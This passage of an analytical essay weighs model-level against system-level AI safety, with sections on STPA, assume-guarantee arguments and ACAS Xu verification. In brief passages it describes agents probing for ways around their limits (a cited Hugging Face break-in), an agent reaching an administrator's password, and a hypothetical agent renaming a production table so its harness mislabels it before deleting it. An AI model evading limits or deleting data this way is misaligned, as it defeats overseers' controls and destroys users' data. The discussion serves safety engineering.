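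Doshi and colleagues derive from this hazard a rule that no email may contain event details its recipient should not see. They want a program outside the agent to check every tool call against such rules before the call runs, using labels that mark data as private or public. To try out the idea, they modelled this setup in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found a leak when the model had no rules. After they added the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

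The result holds whichever language model the agent uses, as someone who wants to assure the loop would hope. But it requires correct labels and covers only the hazards that the analysts thought to write down. It is also a result about a formal description, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's calls.

Other studies find hazards in parts of the system that a model test would not cover. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyses data scientists who modify the language models in a larger system, and treats their modifications as control actions that can be missing, wrong or badly timed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA. The hazards it finds include a model call that is never logged and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved, neither of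 which a better model would fix.

These studies show that STPA produces sensible hazards and requirements for AI systems. It is harder to show that STPA finds the hazards that matter, and Leveson's best evidence for this comes from a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experts analysed it with HAZOP, the process industry's standard method. They recommended 436 actions but missed a gap in the automation that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA to the same design information and found the gap with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

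This evidence covers only one plant and comes from the method's inventor, who also says more comparisons are needed. A similar blind test on an agent that later caused an incident would be more persuasive than further worked examples.

### What the model cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. Their first example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The web page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the person requesting the email doesn't need to show the model that page. The text itself could appear in an ordinary marketing email, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

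The model that writes the phishing email breaks no rule, so this problem differs from the more familiar complaint that attackers can trick a model into breaking its rules. Whether the email causes harm depends on a part of the state missing from the model's observation o(t), and the attacker decides what goes into o(t). A current agent could open the link before writing the email, but the attacker can put up a harmless page and change it later.

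The essay makes the same argument about disinformation. It cites research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. Someone could ask a scrupulously honest model for accurate news summaries, then add misleading context.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use the outputs. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. Language-model agents now do some of this filtering too, and their performance also depends on what surrounds the model. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, ran 220,000 evaluations of email agents, using 11 models and ten kinds of system prompt. The share of phishing emails that got past a given model depended strongly on its system prompt, and for one model it was under 1% in the best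 configuration.

The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, which does far less harm than blocking all emails. A rule inside the model can therefore be useful even when the model lacks the context, provided that its false alarms do little enough harm.

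They also say that the essay is mainly about misuse, and that they think the argument applies to many other failures, including accidents, "though less strongly". They don't analyse accidents in full. The argument is probably weaker for accidents because the shop, unlike an attacker, wants its agent to have the context. The agent can look for other backups before it deletes anything, and the harness can supply the information it needs. But even a cooperative owner can supply only the context that somebody has recognised as relevant. At Moerdijk, nobody had recognised that the operators needed the rate of temperature increase. STPA is partly a way of finding such gaps in advance.

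Narayanan and Kapoor later addressed accidents and misalignment in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. It describes a future in which people and organisations stay in control and more and more human work consists of controlling AI. This resembles Leveson's picture, in which managers and regulators are also controllers in the loop.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* goes further, calling the alignment of a model "mostly a type error", meaning that alignment isn't the kind of property a model can have. The commenter extends the point to safety, but sets aside "exotic concerns about inner-optimizers", or models that have acquired goals of their own in training. The people who want to assure the model are worried about something close to this exception. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is hard to dismiss agents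 that persistently look for ways around their limits as exotic, whatever the cause turns out to be. The strong version of the view therefore leaves out much of what the two sides disagree about.

### How far operating conditions bound the claim

If safety depends on the whole environment, it can seem impossible to assess. The shop's environment includes its customers, the company that runs its servers and the weather that might flood them, whereas a list of test questions for the model is finite.

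The usual reply is that a safety claim covers only its stated operating conditions. In the tank example, the error dies out if readings arrive within the same step, so that one condition is enough. A clock on the sensor can check it, and the engineer doesn't need to know why a reading might be late.

STPA limits the work in a similar way. Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over, and assume the worst about the rest. The designers of a nuclear power station can't control whether the wind blows towards a city, so they concentrate on preventing a release of radioactive material. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of a shipwreck. Similarly, the shop can keep two copies of its orders without listing every way to lose one.

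This answers the objection for systems like the tank, and for some hazards of the shop's agent. It works less well when people don't know which conditions they are relying on. At Moerdijk, the original catalyst had been shown not to react with ethylbenzene. Its composition then changed over the years, and no one repeated the tests. Similar incidents had happened at other Shell plants, though without an explosion. Leveson says most accidents follow a change in the assumptions behind a design, and recommends writing these assumptions down during the hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. A shop that did this would check its backups again after every update to the model or the harness, but it would still miss any assumption nobody had thought to write down.

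An agent can also break the conditions itself, as in the earlier example of the administrator's password. Unless the shop can keep such passwords out of the agent's reach, its claim about the loop rests partly on a claim about the model's disposition.

Narrow conditions are easier to defend, but they exclude useful work. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task because a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. A coding agent that reads strangers' text and can run almost any command is closer to a general-purpose agent.

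The reply hardly works for misuse. The shop can promise to run its agent within stated conditions, and an auditor can check whether it does, but a phisher makes no such promise. A developer who publishes a model's weights can state the conditions in which the model is safe but cannot enforce them.

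## The case for dividing the safety argument between model and loop

A developer who can't enforce the conditions under which a model is safe can still write them down, and whoever builds a loop around the model can check that the loop meets them. The developer of the shop's model would state how it behaves when its inputs meet certain conditions, and the shop would show that its harness and database keep the inputs within those conditions. Some safety claims would then be about the model and others about the loop, and most of the difficulty would be in combining them.

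### Where an intervention works best

O'Keefe takes this middle position in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe grants that they make several important points, and agrees that some safety measures should go into the system around a model or the setting where people use it. But O'Keefe rejects the blanket version of their thesis, which would rule out working on the model. For each risk, O'Keefe proposes finding the stage between training and use where an intervention works best. This takes skill and careful thought, and no general rule favouring one level is sufficient.

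In the shop example, the model's developer can train it to report a database warning instead of glossing over it, which benefits all of the developer's customers. Only the shop can check whether an intact backup exists, so that check belongs in its own software. *AI safety is not a model property* mentions a legal idea with a similar result, the least cost avoider principle, which puts responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For some misuse, that may be the company hosting the model, because its staff can review hundreds of queries from one account together, while the model has to judge each query as it comes.

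The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't consider it useless to align models. Kapoor also co-wrote *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which describes safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model, but adds that the safety of the base model "remains crucial". *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already said that training a model to refuse harmful instructions can reduce misuse, but that whether an action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development.

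The remaining dispute is partly about the word "property". O'Keefe takes the title *AI safety is sometimes a model property* to mean that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and keep their own title, because a better valve may prevent an explosion without showing that the plant is safe. O'Keefe's test therefore helps a company decide where to focus its effort, but it doesn't show how a fact about the model can be a premise in an argument about the shop's loop.

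### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, come closer to explaining this in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They use "upstream" for work on general-purpose models, which mostly examines what a model can do, whatever the application. Downstream safety is traditional engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

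McDermid and colleagues think downstream engineers could learn from upstream researchers how general-purpose models tend to go wrong. One known tendency is to fail on data that differ from the training data. That alone is too general to help someone design a self-driving car. If the car learned to drive in France and will be sold in Germany, its engineers need to know whether signs mean the same thing in both countries and are the same size, since size affects how far away the camera can detect them. McDermid and colleagues call the general tendencies "deviation classes" and suggest using them as prompts in a hazard analysis. They admit that the idea is speculative, because it is much harder to say what a language model is deviating from than what a valve is deviating from.

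For the shop, one deviation class might be "treats partial success as success". An analyst would go through the agent's commands and ask what would happen if the model made this mistake after a copy, a backup or a payment. The developer is well placed to discover the tendency, but only someone who knows the shop would see that it matters most just before the agent drops a table.

Upstream researchers could in turn adopt the engineers' attention to context and to failures that defeat several safeguards at once. Two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations. Suppose the shop has a second model review each request to drop a table, and each model misreads "finished with warnings" in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the problem in 1 of 10,000 cases, but if they always misread the same messages, both miss it in 1 of 100, and the reviewer adds no protection.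 For this reason, McDermid and colleagues are very sceptical of safety arguments that rely on one AI system to show that another is safe.

McDermid and colleagues also note that engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while published attacks on language models succeed tens of percent of the time. They say the acceptable rate depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out. For example, a high rate might be tolerable with the shop's read-only account.

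Some upstream risks don't feed into any application's safety analysis. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of a model's weights to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. The consequences of such a theft spread too widely for the shop, or any other single user, to analyse, so someone has to make that part of the safety argument for the model itself.

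To connect the parts, they sketch a safety case made of modules. One module contains the claim that a model meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. This claim assumes that the engineers who analysed the whole system found the right requirements. Another claim is that the model still meets them after deployment in the system. The sketch is detailed for models with a single purpose, such as spotting pedestrians, but much less so for general-purpose models.

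Their own experience suggests why that gap may be hard to fill. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three once advised on a flat electric motor analysed this way. A manufacturer might fit one motor on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one motor or two. Covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

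### What would count as a failure

The developer and the shop can't divide the safety argument until they agree on what would count as a failure. David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that people who call language models safe often have no standard for this. An engineer can rate a metal rod for a certain weight, over a certain time and range of temperatures, and then test whether it meets that rating. Manheim says that verifying a model's safety is meaningless without a comparable standard.

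One commenter replied that the same car with the same rod is equally safe whether or not a standard exists, and that the standard affects only whether using the rod is a sensible decision. Another pointed out that people can talk about when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no standard for bears. Manheim agreed that some things are safe or unsafe regardless of what anyone knows, and restated the title as a point about claims, saying that nobody can claim a system is safe in some specific way if nobody can say what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that way. Manheim added that even a vague description of failure would be better than none.

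The restated version seems logically right, and it is the version that matters for assurance. The rod is also an example of a part with a claim of its own. Its rating gives the load it will bear in stated conditions, but doesn't establish that a bridge is safe. The bridge's engineer has to keep the load and the conditions within the rating.

A few claims about language models already have this form. One commenter, who otherwise doubts that a model can be unsafe by itself, praised the research group ARC's tests of GPT-4. The commenter thought they showed that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerously capable without it, and compared this to showing that a car's entertainment system never drives the car off a cliff. Someone else replied that carmakers don't properly isolate the entertainment system from the controls. If that's true,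 the claim about the entertainment system depends on a false condition.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have a method for arguments like these, which they developed to prove things about programs that run side by side. Assume-guarantee reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the surroundings satisfy A, the component satisfies G.
2. The surroundings satisfy A.
3. Therefore the component satisfies G in these surroundings.

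The developer can establish the first premise without seeing the shop, and the shop can establish the second without understanding the model's weights.

Suppose the harness attaches a label to every database table it shows the model, either "production" for real customer data or "test" for data nobody needs. The developer and the shop could then agree on the following:

- **A:** every table with real customer data carries the label "production", and when the model asks a question, the harness waits for an engineer to answer.
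- **G:** the agent never deletes real customer data without an engineer's approval.

The developer tests the first premise, which is an open-loop property, by giving the model many inputs that call for deleting a production table and checking that it asks first. The shop has to trace where the labels come from and compare them with the databases its website uses. It also has to make sure that nobody can forge a label by writing one in a customer comment, and that the harness doesn't reply "continue" to every question when it runs overnight.

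The shop ultimately wants never to lose an order, and G alone doesn't guarantee that. The argument also needs the premise that engineers approve a deletion only when another intact copy exists. In the disk-space story, the first engineer might well have approved deleting the backups, and the second might have approved dropping the old table. OpenAI described the general problem in July 2026, in a passage that jemal young quotes in a forum discussion. When a model works for hours or weeks, OpenAI wrote, checking individual actions "no longer suffices to track the intent of the overall trajectory". An approval request would help more if it included the number of intact copies that remain.

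In practice both premises hold only some of the time, and the failure rates roughly add up:

P(deletion without approval) ≤ P(A fails) + P(G fails although A holds)

Suppose the harness wrongly labels 2% of production tables as test, and the model never asks for approval to delete those. When the label is correct, it fails to ask once in 1,000 deletions. If the agent is equally likely to delete any production table, about 2.1% of the deletions go ahead without approval. Making the model ten times as reliable lowers this only to 2.0%, but halving the labelling errors lowers it to 1.1%. By O'Keefe's test, the shop should fix its labels. If only one production table in 100,000 were mislabelled, nearly all the remaining risk would come from the model, and the developer should act.

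### How the assumption can fail

The environment can make A false without anyone changing the agent. Before a big sale, the shop's engineers might move the website onto the database they had been using for tests, because it has the faster layout. Real orders would then arrive in tables that the harness still labels "test". The model would still pass all of the developer's tests, and the first premise would still be true, but that premise doesn't cover cases where A is false. A cautious model might notice the new orders and ask anyway, but the shop can't count on that because the developer never promised it. The shop would do better to monitor A directly, for example with an alarm that goes off when a payment refers to an order in a test table.

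The agent can also make A false. Suppose the harness labels any table whose name ends in "_prod" as production. An engineer asks the agent to tidy up the table names, and it changes "orders_prod" to "orders_old". Renaming deletes nothing, so the agent has no reason to ask. On the next step, the harness labels the table "test", and the agent deletes it as clutter. The labels were correct when the shop checked them before the run.

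Because the agent's actions affect A, the shop has to argue one step at a time. Let A(t) mean that the labels and the approval process are correct at step t, and G(t) that the agent deletes no real customer data without approval at that step. The argument now needs three premises:

1. A(0) holds.
2. If A has held up to and including step t, then G(t) holds.
3. If A and G have both held up to and including step t, then A(t+1) holds.

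The labels are correct at the start, so the agent's first action satisfies G. The labels are therefore still correct at the next step, and the same reasoning applies at each step for the whole run. Without this order, the argument would be circular, because the labels' correctness and the agent's good behavior would each depend on the other.

Renaming the table violates premise 3, because it satisfies G and makes the next label wrong. The shop could repair the argument by keeping the labels in a file that the agent's account can't change, and by tying them to a table's permanent identifier instead of its name. Or the developer could train the model to ask before it changes anything the labels depend on, but then someone has to list all those things.

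The separate file is the better repair as long as the agent can't change it. Whether it can depends partly on the model, as with the administrator's password, so the shop can't establish premise 3 by inspecting only its own software. An upgrade can strengthen the developer's half of the argument and weaken the shop's, because the new model may ask more reliably before deleting and also be better at finding ways to change the labels.

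### Whether the model's half is a safety claim

Some critics deny that the developer's half is about safety at all. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that developers' frameworks measure what a model can do and how well it is contained, against standards the developers set themselves. It calls this security, which means enforcing a boundary, often around a single component, whereas safety concerns the whole system and the people it affects. The paper accepts that such boundaries can lower real risk, for instance by keeping a model away from dangerous tools. "Asks before deleting production tables" would be a boundary in this sense. The shop still needs it as a premise in its safety argument, but shouldn't treat it as proof that the whole system is safe.

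*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) raises a more serious objection. It agrees with Leveson that claims about software safety are meaningless without the context in which the software operates, and it calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical settings, it suggests simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse properly. A defender of dividing the argument can reply that A supplies the missing context, so the developer isn't claiming that the model is safe everywhere. But this reply works only if A is specific enough for the shop to check. A developer with thousands of customers could write a separate A for every kind of use, which is the electric-motor problem on a much larger scale. Or it could write a single A for everybody, such as "the operator provides accurate information about the environment", but then the shop couldn't tell whether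 it had met that condition until something went wrong.

The number of assumptions also grows when companies connect their agents. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that an agent and the safeguards around it may together become the system that someone has to assure at the next level up. If a supplier's purchasing agent starts placing and cancelling orders through the shop's agent, the supplier will rely on the shop's promise not to lose those orders. The shop has to add assumptions about the supplier's agent, including what it might write in the order notes.

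## Whether verified network properties make a safe control loop: aircraft collision avoidance

The shop has no equations for how its customers or a supplier's agent behave, so it is hard to say exactly what a proof about the model alone would miss. This is easier to study in aircraft collision avoidance, where the aircraft follow known equations, the networks are small enough to run millions of times, and researchers have tried to prove safety both for the networks alone and for the closed loop.

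### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype looked up its decisions in a table that at first took up hundreds of gigabytes (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*). Engineers thinned the table to about 2 gigabytes. That may still be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table using a few megabytes.

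The system has seven inputs:

- the distance between the aircraft it protects (its "own" aircraft) and an intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the own aircraft's
- the own aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, which is zero if they fly at the same altitude
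- the previous advisory

It chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are left and right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

The last two inputs select a network. Each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine time settings has its own network, for a total of 45. The selected network takes the other five inputs and gives each advisory a score, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. An advisory therefore affects the next inputs by moving the aircraft, and it also helps select the network that receives them.

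### What property φ3 guarantees

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a program that either proves an open-loop property of a network or finds an input that violates it. They tried it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The third, φ3, concerns an intruder that is dead ahead and closing. Its set X contains every input that meets these conditions:

- The aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart.
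- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The two headings are almost exactly opposite.
- The own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

φ3 requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score for any of these inputs, so the network has to advise a turn. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks that φ3 applies to. Testing individual inputs could not have proved it, because X contains infinitely many.

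But the aircraft in φ3 are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. ACAS Xu is supposed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Even if these two start 1,800 feet apart, they are within 500 feet of each other after 0.67 seconds. In that time, the strongest turn moves the own aircraft about 12 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision happens whatever the network advises.

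The property is still a reasonable check that the networks learned the table, since a network that reported no conflict here would be badly wrong. A similar property that began several miles out would leave time to turn, but it too would cover only one advisory. A network could alternate between advising left and right turns, satisfying "advise a turn" every time, while the aircraft flew roughly straight.

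Another of the ten properties, φ2, requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They report that this turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. They did not determine whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids collisions.

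### Forward and backward reachability

To answer that question, researchers calculate which states the loop can get into. *Forward reachability* starts from the set X(0) of all permitted starting states and works out where they can lead, one step at a time:

X(t+1) = g(X(t)), where g(s) = f(s, π(s))

Here g is one pass through the loop. The network outputs an action π(s), deterministically in this case, and the plant f responds. If none of the sets up to X(60) contains a collision, the loop is safe for 60 steps.

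The exact sets are usually too hard to compute. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, tools instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain the real one. If the larger set contains no collision, neither does the real one. If it does contain a collision, the result is inconclusive, because that collision may lie outside the real set.

The surplus can grow quickly. Suppose a taxiing aircraft is up to 10 feet to either side of the centreline, and each second its controller removes 90% of the error. The error x becomes x − 0.9x, so after one second it is at most 1 foot. A crude tool might bound the two terms separately, adding an error of up to 10 feet to a correction of up to 9 feet in either direction, and get a bound of 19 feet. This calculation ignores the fact that the correction always opposes the error. Much of the research in this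 field is about keeping track of such connections without too much computation.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used forward reachability on the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude. They set up ten encounters, including a head-on approach and several in which one aircraft overtakes the other. In each, both speeds were fixed, and the aircraft guided by the networks could start anywhere in an area 10,000 feet by 400 feet. They proved that this aircraft stayed safe in all ten encounters. The faster of their two tools took about three minutes per encounter on average, and the slower one about 39 hours. They did not intend the ten encounters to cover every situation the system might face.

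*Backward reachability* starts from the collisions and computes which states could have come just before them, then which could have come before those. The loop is unsafe if a chain of these predecessors leads back to a permitted starting state, and safe if none does. This direction suits collision avoidance because the collisions occupy a small region around the intruder, whereas an encounter can start from almost anywhere.

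### Stepping back from every collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used the backward direction to examine all 45 networks across their full range of speeds and angles. To make the problem as easy for the system as they reasonably could, they assumed that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range. The real system would have to cope with noise, delay and turning intruders, but it should at least be safe without them.

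They also changed the controller slightly, by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the network. All states in one grid cell then give the network the same input, so a single run of the network determines the advisory for the whole cell. The method goes as follows:

1. Divide all the collision states into cells. Each cell has a small range of positions, speeds and headings, together with the advisory that the aircraft has just followed.
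2. Step back one second. Under a known advisory, such as a weak right turn, the motion is reversible, so the exact set of states one second earlier follows from the equations.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the system would really have advised a weak right turn. This means running each of the five networks that could have been in use, once for every grid cell that overlaps the set.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. Stop when there are none left, or when one of them is a valid starting state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart.

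If every chain runs out of predecessors before reaching a valid start, the rounded system is safe. If a chain reaches a valid start, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, they make the grid finer and try again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof that some rounded version is safe or with a real collision in the original system.

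### The collisions

The first grid had cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. That gives 4 positions, 11 own speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 altitude cases (level with each other, or closing vertically), and multiplying these makes 1,267,200 partitions of the collision states. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four in detail, including two that they found in later searches:

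| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the own aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turned the own aircraft back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft were closing vertically, and the system kept advising right turns until they met |
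| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

The proofs of φ3 were correct, but φ3 did not apply at any point in these four collisions because the own aircraft flew slower than 980 feet per second, which is outside the set X.

The second case is the most troubling. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the own aircraft was already moving away from its path. Their starting positions and speeds show that they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the system advised right turns for 54 seconds and turned the own aircraft nearly 90 degrees, which brought it within about 250 feet of the intruder. A gentle right turn with an intruder ten miles behind doesn't look like an unsafe output, but the advisories that followed made it one.

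In the last case, Bak and Tran think the collision probably resulted from the way the input represents an angle. A direction almost straight behind is near −180 degrees on one side and near 180 on the other. When the intruder crossed from one side to the other, the real situation hardly changed, but the input jumped by almost 360 degrees. Engineers could fix this by retraining the networks or by representing the direction differently in the input, so it is unclear whether the fault lies in the model or its surroundings.

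In principle, a better list than the ten properties would have forbidden those right turns. If a region of states contains every permitted start and no collisions, and the network's advisory always keeps the aircraft inside the region, the loop is safe. A tool could check the rule "in these states, never give an advisory that leads out of the region" on the network alone, because it is a property of single outputs. But nobody can write down the region without knowing how the aircraft move, so the closed-loop analysis has to come first to determine which open-loop property is worth proving. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that looked for such regions.

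### The speeds at which the loop is safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved that the rounded system was safe for all starting positions, headings and intruder speeds. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found the collision at 964.

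This is a closed-loop property that states its operating conditions, but the conditions are narrow. 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, roughly the speed of sound at airliner cruising altitude. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The proof demonstrates the method well, but it would be of little use to someone operating an ordinary drone.

### Proof compared with simulation

Engineers had originally tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise and with manoeuvres drawn from a statistical model of air traffic. To see how many collisions random testing would find under their own assumptions, Bak and Tran ran simulations without noise, choosing the starting states evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million for each altitude case:

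| | Same altitude | Closing vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found by stepping back | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 means about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches found none. An engineer who ran one batch would probably have concluded that aircraft closing vertically were safe. The simulated collisions at the same altitude were also much alike. On average, the own aircraft flew at about 133 feet per second and the intruder at about 998. None of these collisions had an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, although stepping back found a collision with an intruder at 390.

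Simulation estimates how often collisions happen, which neither the backward search nor STPA does. At the same altitude, the rate was 17.07 collisions in 1.5 million encounters, or about one in 88,000. Pilots wouldn't see this rate, because real encounters aren't spread evenly over all speeds and angles, but an engineer who knew the real distribution could sample from it instead.

Aviation engineers often judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without it. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions, as with the intruder from behind. A regulator might accept a system that prevents a hundred collisions for each one it causes, but should still know about the collisions it causes, especially if changing the networks would remove them.

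### What the proofs leave out

The results concern networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so they are not evidence that the current system is unsafe. The original networks do produce the collisions, but only in a simplified model of flight in which an aircraft changes its rate of turn instantly.

The safety proof has more gaps than the evidence for the collisions. It covers the rounded system, but the original networks receive slightly different inputs, so they could give a different advisory near the edge of a cell. Bak and Tran suggest that engineers could close this gap by building the rounding into the real system, which would then behave like a large lookup table. This would be a change outside the model to make the loop verifiable, and it would probably make the controller perform slightly worse. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft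 that meet head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the danger zone in less than half a second, so in principle they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to cover the time between checks.

Collisions are much more common when the intruder doesn't fly straight. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million simulations for each of several kinds of encounter. When they varied all the starting conditions, collisions were 50 to 75 times as common when the intruder turned steadily as when it flew straight. No system could guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft. They also proposed harder versions of the problem, with position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns, and delays of up to a quarter of a second. These delays are a milder form of the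 late readings that made the water tank unstable. They believed that no tool available in 2023 could verify even the version with straight flight and perfect sensors for all starting conditions without rounding.

### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

The tools have improved since then, but they still handle only small systems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, introduced a tool called CLIPPER and tested it on 12 standard problems with between 2 and 12 state variables. CLIPPER puts the network and the plant into one calculation, which preserves more of the connection between an error and its correction. When its bounds are too loose to prove safety, it splits the set of states, or the possible behaviours of one of the network's units, and tries each part separately. These are six of the problems:

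| System | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Simple model of a car | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Proved in 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 865 s |
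| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Not solved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Not solved |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems. In four of those 10, the safety claim was false, and solving the problem meant computing the reachable set. None of the five other tools solved a problem that CLIPPER couldn't, and none solved the quadrotor or docking problems. All the controllers receive the true state, with no sensor error. Akinwande and colleagues say that the best tools can't yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

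The main obstacle is the number of variables. If each variable is divided into 100 parts, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by combining forward and backward reachability. More frequent control can also make safety harder to prove, even though it usually improves steering. As ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues explain, if an aircraft adjusts its steering ten times a second instead of once, the tool has ten times as many steps to analyse, and its overestimate of the states the aircraft can reach grows at each step.

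Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) drop the assumption of perfect sensing in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, without analysing the network itself, then put a bound on the errors and assumed the worst ones within it at every moment. The aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the bound is just wide enough to cover 99.68% of the measured errors, but the same controller can fail if the bound covers 99.7%.

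This is assume-guarantee reasoning. The reachability calculation shows that the loop is safe if the model's errors stay within the bound. The assumption about the model is the weak part, because about 3 in 1,000 of the measured errors exceeded the bound, and a real camera in bad weather might produce more such errors.

Lin and colleagues also studied a rover that drives in the dark, steered by a neural network. The rover becomes less certain of its position the longer its headlights are off. They calculated how long it could safely drive unlit from each state, and used the result as a rule for switching on the lights. The rule keeps the rover safe without changing the network. They also compared their calculation with random simulation, using the planning algorithm that the network had learned to imitate. Simulation missed many unsafe states, even with 10,000 runs from each grid point.

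### Why these methods don't reach language-model agents

Large language models differ most obviously from the ACAS Xu networks in size, with many billions of weights compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. Bak and Tran's method only has to run the network, so it would work on a network of any size if there were few enough inputs to try. Five input variables with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

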